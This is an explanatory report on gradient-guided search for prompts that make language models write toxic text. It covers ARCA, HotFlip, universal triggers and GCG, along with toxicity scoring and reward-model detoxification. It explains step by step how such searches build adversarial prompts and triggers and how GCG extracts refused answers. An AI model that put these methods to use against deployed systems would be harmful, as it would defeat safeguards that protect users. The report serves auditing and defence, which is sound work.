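# Finding toxic language model outputs by discrete optimisation, and reducing toxicity with reward models

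## What counts as a toxic output and how it is scored

A language model takes an opening text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation, called the completion. Some completions contain insults, slurs or threats even though nothing in the prompt called for them, and researchers call such output toxic. Some researchers build algorithms that search for the prompts that produce it, so that developers learn of a failure before users run into it. Others work on detoxification, which means changing a model, or the way it generates text, to make toxic output rarer. Both groups go through far more text than people could read, so they use a program to score its toxicity, and nearly every result in the field depends on what that score measures.

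### How a language model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word *Trägheit* (inertia), which splits into three tokens. At every step the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, the textbook gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

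Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "all" in this case, so a given prompt has exactly one completion. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) define the i-th output token o_i under greedy decoding as the token v with the highest p(v | x, o_1, …, o_(i−1)), where x is the prompt. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Most chat systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

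Two common adjustments make sampling less random. The first divides the model's raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The second, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a set total. With a total of 0.9, it drops "that" from the toy example and keeps the other three tokens.

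Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a harmless next token and 0.30 to an abusive one. Greedy decoding will never choose the abusive token, but plain sampling will choose it 30% of the time. A toxicity figure therefore means little unless the decoding rule is reported with it.

The same probabilities give a rough measure of fluency called perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is P^(−1/n), where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" after it has 0.77, the pair has probability 0.34 and perplexity 1.7. A model that gives four words equal probability at each step would score 4. Lower values usually mean more natural text. Researchers use perplexity to tell plausible prompts from gibberish, and to check that a detoxified model can still predict ordinary prose. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split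 text into tokens in the same way.

### Why the training text matters

Developers first train a model to predict each next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. This training favours whichever token actually came next, abusive or not. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that an automatic scorer rated as toxic 4.3% of the roughly 8 million web documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. In an open replica of the collection, the share was 2.1%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports similar shares for newer and larger collections: 4.1% for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 2.11% and 3.9% for C4 and FineWeb, two filtered datasets. The 2025 figures also cover sexual content and illegal activities, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier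 ones.

Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 a little further on non-toxic documents and another on toxic ones. They then sampled 25 completions for each of many harmless prompts. The original model wrote at least one toxic completion for 48% of the prompts, compared with 23% for the model given extra non-toxic text and 77% for the one given extra toxic text. This is fairly direct evidence that the training text drives the behaviour, though the 23% also suggests that a model does not easily lose what it learned earlier. According to Jurafsky and Martin, filtering the text before training makes models only somewhat less toxic, and also makes them worse at detecting toxicity.

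### The definition, and what it leaves out

Most of this research uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Jigsaw is a unit of Google that builds tools for online discussion. Shelar and Desell quote the definition in *ToxSearch*, which describes a recent search method, as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition suits a moderator of a newspaper's comment section, and it depends on how a reader would react.

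This definition misses much of what people mean by a harmful output. Calm, courteous instructions for making a weapon would not drive anyone out of a discussion, and neither would confident but wrong medical advice. Jurafsky and Martin treat suggestions of dangerous or illegal acts as a separate problem from verbal abuse. It is best to keep the two apart, because a low toxicity score is almost no evidence that a text is safe to act on. Most readings of the definition do cover demeaning stereotypes in polite language, but automatic scorers can overlook them because they rely on swearwords and other obvious cues.

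### How a scorer learns from human ratings

The definition does not specify who the reader is, but in practice the readers are paid raters. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released about 1.8 million comments from online forums, now known as Civil Comments. Raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Each comment's label is the fraction of its raters who found it toxic, so a comment that three out of ten raters found toxic is labelled 0.3. By that measure, about 8% of the comments are toxic. Borkan and colleagues intended the dataset to test existing scorers for bias, but others have since trained scorers on it.

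To train a toxicity scorer, researchers usually start with a network pretrained on a lot of text and add a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They feed it rated comments and adjust it to bring its output closer to the labels. For a label y and a score s, the usual penalty is −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], which is smallest when s equals y. If each label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, the scorer learns to estimate what share of raters would object. A score of 0.9 then means that most raters would probably object, but it indicates little about severity, so a petty but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

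Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, replaced the fractional labels with two classes. They counted a comment as toxic if its label was at least 0.5 and as non-toxic only if its label was exactly 0, which gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments. Their scorer was therefore not trained on the borderline cases, nearly 400,000 comments (more than a fifth of the total) that some raters but fewer than half had found toxic.

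Most studies measure toxicity with Perspective API instead of training their own scorer. Jigsaw has offered the service for free since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A researcher sends the API a text and receives scores for six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. The version that Gehman and colleagues used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Given a random toxic comment and a random non-toxic one, it scored the toxic one higher 97% of the time. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that covers many languages and reads raw bytes instead of tokens, because a fixed vocabulary can miss misspellings and emoji.

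Sources disagree about whether the Perspective API score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one, saying that Jigsaw had calibrated it, so that about 80% of comments with a score of 0.8 should be toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critical review of the service, calls the score uncalibrated and objects that researchers use an ad hoc threshold to label text as toxic or not. The usual threshold is 0.5.

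Gehman and colleagues also compared the scorer with their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. The samples are small, but they suggest that the scorer matches human judgement less closely on machine-written text, which is the kind of text this report covers.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

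The standard test set for toxic completions is also called RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands spanning the range of toxicity scores, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as the prompt. After cleaning, 21,744 prompts were themselves toxic and 77,272 were not. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens.

This sample is deliberately hard. Half of the sentences scored above 0.5, compared with a few per cent of web documents, but only about a fifth of the prompts did. So more than 27,000 of the harmless prompts, at least a third, come from sentences that turn toxic later. A model that imitates the web faithfully should produce toxic text for many of them. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

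Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 completions per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and reported two metrics. Faal and colleagues later reported the same two metrics using 20 completions per prompt.

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the completions of one prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or more.

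Suppose two prompts have four completions each, scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the second. The highest scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.5. The toxicity probability is 50%, since one of the two prompts has a completion above the toxicity threshold. But only one of the eight completions is toxic, and the average score is 0.225.

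The chance of at least one toxic completion rises with the number sampled. If 5% of a model's completions are toxic, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, for 20 completions and 72% for 25. Both metrics describe the worst of several attempts rather than a typical one, which is sensible for a system that answers millions of people but easy to misread. On harmless prompts, five models from 2018 to 2020 had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60, with GPT-2 at 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's figure would mean that about 2.6% of its completions were toxic. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the real share must be somewhat higher, but it could still be far below half.

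Comparisons of toxicity figures are much more reliable within one paper, with the same prompts and the same version of the scorer, than across papers. Faal and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.23 for an unmodified GPT-2 on 2,000 harmless prompts with 20 completions each, while Gehman and colleagues got 0.48 for a model of about the same size with 25 completions. Going from 25 completions to 20 can lower the figure by a fifth at most. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts and from changes to Perspective API between the two studies.

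### Searching for toxic output and making it rarer

A test set can reveal failures only on the prompts it contains. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token prompts, too many to test. Finding the prompts that cause failures is therefore a problem of discrete optimisation, which means searching for the best option among separate choices rather than along a continuous range. Jones and colleagues search for a prompt x and an output o such that o is the greedy completion of x and the pair scores highly on an auditing objective, a function that measures how closely the pair matches the behaviour of interest. For toxicity, the objective can give high scores to pairs that combine a harmless prompt with a toxic output.

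Searching for toxic outputs requires a scorer, or at least a supply of rated text. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues took their target outputs from Civil Comments, keeping 992 comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the raters had found toxic. In another, they included a toxicity classifier's scores in the objective. Shelar and Desell's algorithm directly maximises the toxicity score from Perspective API.

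Detoxification uses the same kind of number with the sign reversed. Faal and colleagues want a completion that follows naturally from the prompt and contains no toxicity. They train GPT-2 to maximise the score that a second model, the reward model, gives its text. This score is high when the reward model classifies the text as non-toxic. They then grade the result with Perspective API. Using separate programs for reward and grading is better than using one for both, but the two are not independent. The raters of Civil Comments worked from the guidelines that Jigsaw had published for Perspective API, so both programs learned much the same definition of toxicity.

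## How gradient-guided search finds a toxic completion

Jones and colleagues built ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) for this search. It starts with a prompt and an output of random tokens, then swaps one token at a time until the model's greedy completion of a harmless prompt is toxic. Nobody has to write the prompt or guess the toxic output in advance. Much of the method comes from earlier work on fooling text classifiers, and ARCA also proved good at fooling them.

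### The search problem

Let x be a prompt of m tokens, o an output, f(x) the greedy completion of x, and φ the auditing objective. In symbols, the problem is:

maximise φ(x, o) over all x and o, subject to f(x) = o

The objective φ can be simple. A search for prompts that complete to a particular name sets φ to 1 if the output is that name and 0 otherwise. A search for French prompts that complete to English sets φ to the sum of a score for how French the prompt is and a score for how English the output is. To search for a different behaviour, a developer only needs to change φ.

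GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so testing every three-token prompt at a thousand prompts per second would take about 4,000 years. If the search also covers two-token outputs, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, prompt-output pairs. Each prompt has exactly one greedy completion, so only one pair in 2.5 billion matches a prompt with its greedy completion, and few of those show the behaviour of interest. Adding a fourth prompt token multiplies both the search time and the number of pairs by 50,000.

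Optimisers usually search large spaces by following a gradient, but a choice among discrete tokens has no gradient. The constraint on the greedy completion is also discontinuous, since a small rise in a token's probability doesn't change the completion until that token becomes the most likely one.

### Replacing the constraint with a probability

Jones and colleagues drop the constraint and reward the model's probability for the output instead:

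maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the whole output, the product of its token probabilities, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. With λ at zero, the search would pair a harmless prompt with the most toxic output available, even if the model would never write it. With a very large λ, the search would favour predictable pairs that score poorly on φ. At values in between, a small rise in the output's probability improves the objective even while greedy decoding still produces a different output.

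If an output has a probability above 0.5, it is guaranteed to be the greedy completion. The output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each token is at least as probable as the whole output, whatever its length. For example, if a two-token output has token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, then p(o | x) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each token therefore has a probability of at least 0.56, which leaves at most 0.44 for all other tokens at that position combined, so greedy decoding chooses it.

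If an output's probability is below 0.5, greedy decoding may still produce it, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 have a product of 0.12, but greedy decoding still picks them if no other token reaches 0.4 at the first step or 0.3 at the second. Jones and colleagues report that this happens often, at probabilities far below 0.5. ARCA therefore runs the greedy decoding and checks that f(x) = o before it returns a pair. A system that samples its answers would produce the output in this example about one time in eight, so a successful search doesn't mean that users would see the text every time.

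Since the prompt determines the output, one could also search over prompts alone and maximise φ(x, f(x)), but this gives the search little guidance when the target behaviour is rare. Suppose the goal is a prompt about the weather that the model completes with the name of a fruit. If the search starts from "cold wet morning", probably none of the prompts one token away completes to a fruit, so they all score the same. If the output is a separate variable, the search can set it to "plum" immediately and then look for prompts that make "plum" more likely. It can then detect a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, long before "plum" becomes the greedy completion.

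### One token at a time

Coordinate ascent means improving one variable while all the others stay fixed. When ARCA updates position i of the output, the score of a candidate token v is

s_i(v) = φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(o with v at position i | x)

In each round, ARCA goes through the prompt positions in order, then the output positions. It stops when f(x) = o and φ is above a chosen threshold, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Like any search that changes one token at a time, it can get stuck at a pair that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. The usual remedy is to start again from new random tokens, and Jones and colleagues ran every search several times.

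Computing s_i(v) exactly requires one forward pass (a run of the language model) for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single update takes 50,000 passes, and updating each of the five tokens in a three-token prompt and two-token output once takes 250,000. ARCA therefore needs a way to discard nearly all the candidates with little compute before computing s_i(v) exactly for the rest.

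### Ranking the vocabulary with a gradient

The shortcut comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who wanted to make text classifiers fail by changing a few characters. They represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that character's slot. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one slot to another. A backward pass through the classifier yields the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error J would change with each number in the input. The estimated effect of the replacement is the gradient in b's slot minus the gradient in a's slot:

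∂J/∂x^(b) − ∂J/∂x^(a)

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" changed a classifier's label for a news item about Soweto's centenary from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. If the current token c has embedding e_c, and ∇ is the gradient of the score with respect to e_c, then replacing c with a token v, whose embedding is e_v, should change the score by about (e_v − e_c) · ∇. The e_c term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on e_v · ∇. For all the models they used, computing this for the whole vocabulary took less computation than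 one forward pass. They then computed the actual score for the best few candidates.

A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows how this can go wrong. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "sun", (2, 2) for "rain" and (4, 0) for "snow", and let the true score of an embedding (a, b) be 3a + b − a²/2. The current token is "sun", where the score is 2.5 and the gradient is (2, 1).

| Token | Exact score | Dot product with the gradient at "sun" | Estimated score | Dot product with the average gradient |
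|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| rain | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 3.33 |
| snow | 4 | 8 | 8.5 | 2.67 |

The dot product ranks "snow" first, although "rain" is the better choice. The estimate extends the slope at "sun" in a straight line, while the true score bends downwards as a grows. The error is small for "rain" (6.5 instead of 6) and large for "snow" (8.5 instead of 4), which is further from "sun". A search that computes exact scores for the top two candidates will still choose "rain", but one that keeps only the top candidate will choose "snow", because the exact check can't recover a token that the ranking has already excluded.

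### How ARCA splits the score

This approximation fails when the search also changes the output. A language model uses a token's embedding only to predict the tokens that come after it. The gradient of log p(o | x) at output position i therefore reflects how the token there affects the probability of later tokens, but doesn't include how likely the model is to write that token. At the last output position there are no later tokens, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to rank tokens.

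Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the output has two tokens, the second of which is currently "blue". The model gives "very" a probability of 0.1 after the prompt, and "blue" a probability of 0.05 after "very". It gives "navy" a probability of only 0.0001 after the prompt, but "blue" a probability of 0.6 after "navy". The gradient accounts only for the second step, where "navy" looks twelve times better. Over both steps, "very blue" has a probability of 0.005 and "navy blue" 0.00006, so "very" is about 80 times better.

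ARCA's solution follows from the chain rule of probability. Write o_<i for the output tokens before position i and o_>i for those after it. Then

log p(o_<i, v, o_>i | x) = log p(o_<i, v | x) + log p(o_>i | x, o_<i, v)

and the score of a candidate splits into two terms:

- **autoregressive term:** λ log p(o_<i, v | x)
- **linear term:** φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(o_>i | x, o_<i, v)

The gradient misses the autoregressive term, but a single forward pass gives its exact value for all 50,000 candidates. Computing the linear term exactly would take a separate pass for each candidate, because v is now part of the input, so ARCA uses gradients to approximate it. When ARCA updates a prompt token, the whole output comes later, so the autoregressive term drops out and only the linear term remains.

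ARCA also changes where it takes the gradient. Call the linear term g(v). Its first-order approximation around some token u is

g(v) ≈ g(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇g(u)

HotFlip and Wallace and colleagues' method use the current token as u. ARCA instead picks k tokens u_1, …, u_k at random, computes the gradient at each and averages the results:

g(v) ≈ e_v · (1/k) Σ_j ∇g(u_j) + a constant

The constant does not depend on v, so it does not affect the ranking. In the toy vocabulary, the gradients at the three tokens are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and their average is (0.67, 1). The last column of the table gives the resulting dot products, which correctly rank the tokens as "rain", "snow", "sun". The example favours the method because the average covers the entire vocabulary.

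Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for tokens far from the current one. One of their experiments suggests that averaging helps. When they fixed the output beforehand, the autoregressive term could not affect the ranking, but ARCA still did better than a competing method that uses a single gradient at the current token.

A complete update of one position has four steps:

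1. Place each of 32 random tokens at the position and compute their gradients in one batch.
2. Take the dot product of the average gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary and, for an output position, add the autoregressive term.
3. Compute the exact score of the 32 highest-ranked tokens.
4. Put the best of them in the position and check whether the pair now meets the stopping conditions.

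Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients and 32 candidates, the most that would reliably fit in a graphics card's memory, and allowed at most 50 rounds. For a three-token prompt and a two-token output, 50 rounds require 250 updates and 8,000 exact scores, compared with 12.5 million scores for coordinate ascent without the shortcut. Each ARCA run took at most a minute on a single card.

### Scoring toxicity token by token

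To find a harmless prompt with a toxic output, Jones and colleagues use this objective:

φ(x, o) = Σ_i log(1 − t(x_i)) + Σ_i log t(o_i)

Here t(v) is the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the token v is toxic by itself. The first sum is close to zero when every prompt token is harmless, and the second is close to zero when every output token is toxic. Toxic prompt tokens and harmless output tokens make φ more negative. Because t(v) never changes, the search can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and look it up afterwards, so this part of the score is exact even at the ranking stage.

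Suppose a prompt has two tokens with t = 0.01 and the output has two tokens with t = 0.9 and 0.8. Then φ is about −0.35. Replacing the second output token with a neutral word with t = 0.01 lowers φ to −4.73, even though the phrase may be just as insulting. Jones and colleagues count successes more leniently, requiring every prompt token to have t below 0.01 but only one output token to have t above 0.5.

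Scoring tokens in isolation is crude, since the toxicity of a text depends on how its words combine. Jones and colleagues still decided against using a neural classifier that reads the whole text, because they found such classifiers "susceptible to hacking". The optimiser returned pairs that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. They mention this only briefly and don't report how often it happened.

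ARCA's methods build on HotFlip, which uses gradients to find text that a classifier gets wrong. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a news item, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than nine items in ten. Human readers hardly noticed a difference in meaning, and their median accuracy was 87.5% on the original texts and 85.7% on the altered ones. ARCA can choose nearly every token freely, so it has far more ways to find a classifier's mistakes. A table of single-token scores is harder to exploit because it contains no interactions between tokens. Some entries may still be wrong, but a person can look them up and correct them.

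The objective misses anything that depends on context. A demeaning sentence made of ordinary words scores badly as an output, so the search tends to avoid it. The objective can also accept a prompt that isn't innocuous as a whole. In several of the published examples about celebrities, each prompt token passes the test separately, but together the tokens already hint at a crime or a sexual offence. This makes the model's toxic completion less surprising than the objective suggests.

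The experiments with fixed outputs from Civil Comments do not use the classifier, because human raters had already judged the outputs toxic. But a search could succeed just by putting the target output in the prompt, since a model will often continue a repeated word with the same word. Jones and colleagues therefore ban prompt tokens that also appear in the output, along with near-copies that differ only in capitalisation or ending.

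### Making the prompts more natural

Nothing so far requires the prompt to make sense, and many of the prompts that ARCA finds are gibberish. One remedy is to add a fluency term to the objective:

φ_perp(x) = (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{i=2..m} log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

This term is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens after the first, which is the negative logarithm of their perplexity. If the second and third tokens of a three-token prompt have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the term is −1.96 and the perplexity is about 7. If both probabilities are 0.0001, the term is −9.21 and the perplexity is 10,000.

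Jones and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 on this term when searching over both prompts and outputs. At 0.6, the more fluent prompt gains about 4.4 points, roughly as much as the neutral output word lowered the score in the earlier example. A high weight can therefore make the search trade toxicity for fluency, choosing a natural prompt with a milder output.

The other remedy is to fix the first few tokens. Jones and colleagues used openings such as "She said" and "Did you hear that", or a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a", and let ARCA change only the tokens after them. A fixed opening makes the prompt start like a real sentence and lets a developer focus the audit, for example on statements about a particular person.

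Even with both remedies, many prompts remain ungrammatical, and Jones and colleagues list finding more natural prompts as an open problem. A garbled prompt proves that the model can produce the toxic text, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary user would ever run into it.

### Auditing before release or filtering at run time

Jones and colleagues prefer to search for bad pairs before release rather than score every conversation and block whatever scores high. This is partly because of speed, since a filter has to score each answer while the user waits, whereas an audit takes that time only once. They add that blocking is sometimes not an option, because a model that controls a robot or a car may have to keep giving instructions mid-movement.

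The argument from speed is much weaker than it was in 2023. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, its first run-time classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. The newer version adds only about 1% to computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one request in 2,000. These classifiers guard against attempts to extract dangerous information, so the figures may not be exactly the same for toxicity, but they show that a filter no longer has to be slow or expensive. The point about robots still stands, but it matters much less for a chatbot, which can write another answer or decline.

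They also argue that filters block harmless text, and that these mistakes harm some groups more than others, though an auditor can discard a false alarm. For the unequal harm they cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), whose results only partly support this claim. Xu and colleagues tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2. One was a filter that generates ten completions and returns the least toxic, and the others retrained the model or steered its generation. All four produced worse text for prompts in African-American English than for prompts in White-aligned English. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities.

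Xu and colleagues blame the rated comments that all four methods rely on, in which such language is too often labelled toxic. An audit doesn't cause this harm, but it also doesn't fix the model, and a developer who repairs the model with the same kind of data can give it the same bias.

The argument from partial coverage is stronger. An audit only needs φ to pick out a few instances of a failure, because the developer can then recognise the pattern and address the rest, whereas a filter lets through every instance that φ misses. The audit's advantage depends on the repair also working for prompts that the search never found.

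There is also a theoretical case against relying on filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. Their construction hides the harmful request in a puzzle that takes a set amount of computing to solve, which the model has time for but a much faster filter does not. They prove a similar result for filters that check outputs.

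Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof are contrived. They also note that output filters are easy to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise. Insults and slurs often are, so the result is a weaker objection to toxicity filters than to filters for, say, dangerous technical plans. ARCA would probably do no better against the contrived models, since a search that starts from random tokens has almost no chance of assembling a valid puzzle.

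Jones and colleagues note that a failed search does not prove that a model is safe, and that ARCA cannot look for failures that take more than a single prompt and its output to describe. ARCA also needs the model's gradients, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's system cannot use it. The researchers accept that attackers could use the same tool, but judge that the chance to fix failures before release outweighs this risk.

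This kind of search also does not measure how often a failure will occur, because its prompts are not a sample of what users write. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address that question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate, for each test query, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

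Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies and later measured 63.4. For hate, they predicted 25.1 and measured 39.0. These estimates are useful, and ARCA provides none like them, but both were more than a third too low.

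The simulation is likely to miss very rare failures, which a targeted search is better at finding. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues also found that, for a typical category, rates of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system's instructions may explain some of that variation. Even so, an accurate forecast can go out of date while the model is in use, which is a good reason to keep monitoring after release.

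## What gradient-guided search has found, and how its algorithms compare

ARCA is one of several algorithms that use gradients to decide which tokens to try. The others differ in what they keep fixed, where they take the gradient and how many positions they consider at once. These differences greatly affect how often an algorithm succeeds. On the same three-token targets, ARCA succeeded twice as often as one alternative and about fourteen times as often as another. But most of the prompts these algorithms find are gibberish, and working out what a developer can learn about a model from them takes some care.

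### One trigger for many inputs

ARCA looks for one prompt and one output. Wallace and colleagues, whose ranking method ARCA adapts, had looked for something more general: a short sequence of tokens that causes the same failure whatever text comes with it. They call this a universal trigger. Let t be the trigger, u a user's input, and ℓ(t, u) a loss that falls as the target behaviour becomes more likely. The problem is then:

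minimise the average of ℓ(t, u) over all inputs u in a dataset

The trigger starts as a repeated neutral word, such as "the the the". In each round, the program attaches the current trigger to a batch of inputs, averages the gradients over the batch and ranks the vocabulary for each position. It then goes through the positions from left to right with a beam search, which keeps the best few versions of the trigger rather than just one. A token ranked second at the first position can therefore still be chosen if it combines better with a later token.

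Gradient-guided search worked well against text classifiers. Adding a single word cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%.

Language models tend to continue the user's text fluently, so no trigger can make them produce the same sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore targeted a type of content, racist statements, and searched for a trigger that made a whole set of them more likely. They first took both the target statements and the user inputs from Twitter, but later got similar results with thirty racist statements of their own, about ten words long on average, even when they left user inputs out of the search. They ran the search on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The trigger made that model write racist text after harmless inputs,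 and it also worked on the 345-million-parameter version.

The trigger was not innocuous, though, because one of its four words names a racial group. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) describes small tests of how much the exact wording matters. Only six of the 24 possible orders of the four words still produced coherent racist text, and deleting words made racist output rarer. But when the researchers replaced the group with one that the target statements had never mentioned, the output was still consistently offensive. The trigger seems to work partly through its odd word order and partly by raising a topic on which GPT-2 had learned plenty of abuse. The deletion test used only ten generated sentences per trigger, so its result is only a first indication.

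### AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that reveal what a model learned during pretraining, rather than prompts that make it fail. It studies BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text. Its algorithm adds a few trigger tokens to each input and updates them step by step. It ranks candidate tokens as Wallace and colleagues did, then computes the exact probability of the right answer for each of the top 10 to 100.

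With a prompt found by gradient-guided search, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The search's prompt was a string of unrelated words. Search tends to produce gibberish when nothing in the objective rewards fluency, so gibberish is not in itself a sign of an attack.

When applied to ARCA's problem, AutoPrompt uses a single gradient, whereas ARCA averages several. AutoPrompt also has no equivalent of ARCA's autoregressive term, which accounts for how likely the model is to write an output token.

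GBDA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2021 as an attack on text classifiers, puts off choosing tokens until the end. For every position it stores a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and it can adjust these probabilities in small steps by following a gradient. Jones and colleagues write its goal as

maximise over Θ the expected value of φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x), with x and o drawn from Θ

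where Θ is the full set of probabilities. Computing the expected value exactly would mean scoring every possible sequence. GBDA instead uses random samples that blend the embeddings of several tokens, which keeps the calculation smooth enough to have a gradient. When the search ends, it takes the most probable token at each position.

A blend of tokens can score better than any real token, so rounding it to a real token can lower the score. Suppose the toy vocabulary from the previous section contained only "sun", with embedding (1, 0), and "snow", with embedding (4, 0), and the true score were still 3a + b − a²/2. "Sun" scores 2.5 and "snow" scores 4. A blend of one-third "sun" and two-thirds "snow" has the embedding (3, 0) and scores 4.5, but no word has that embedding, and rounding to "snow" lowers the score to 4. With several positions these losses can add up, which may explain part of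 GBDA's poor results on language models.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the best known of these algorithms. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to get harmful answers from chat models that normally refuse. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose *TROPT* framework brings together many such optimisers, GCG grew out of small changes to AutoPrompt. The main change is that GCG considers swaps at every position, whereas AutoPrompt and ARCA pick one position and look for the best token there. GCG uses gradients to list the most promising tokens for each position, then draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the combined list. It computes the exact loss for each sampled swap and makes the one with the lowest loss.

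In the original settings, GCG optimises 20 tokens and lists 256 candidates for each, then tests 512 of the 5,120 possible swaps. If changing the token at position 3 would no longer help but changing the one at position 17 would help a lot, GCG can change position 17 straight away, while an algorithm that is working on position 3 wastes the step.

| Algorithm | Where it takes the gradient | What one step changes |
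|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | At the current tokens, averaged over a batch of inputs | Each trigger position in turn, keeping several versions |
| AutoPrompt | At the current token | One position |
| GBDA | At blends of tokens | The probabilities at all positions, slightly |
| GCG | At the current tokens, for all positions | The best of the sampled swaps, at any position |
| ARCA | At 32 random tokens, averaged | One position of the prompt or output |

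### What ARCA found in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA on a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion. Both models were trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests, and both are tiny by current standards. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's systems, but they are still a useful test of the algorithms.

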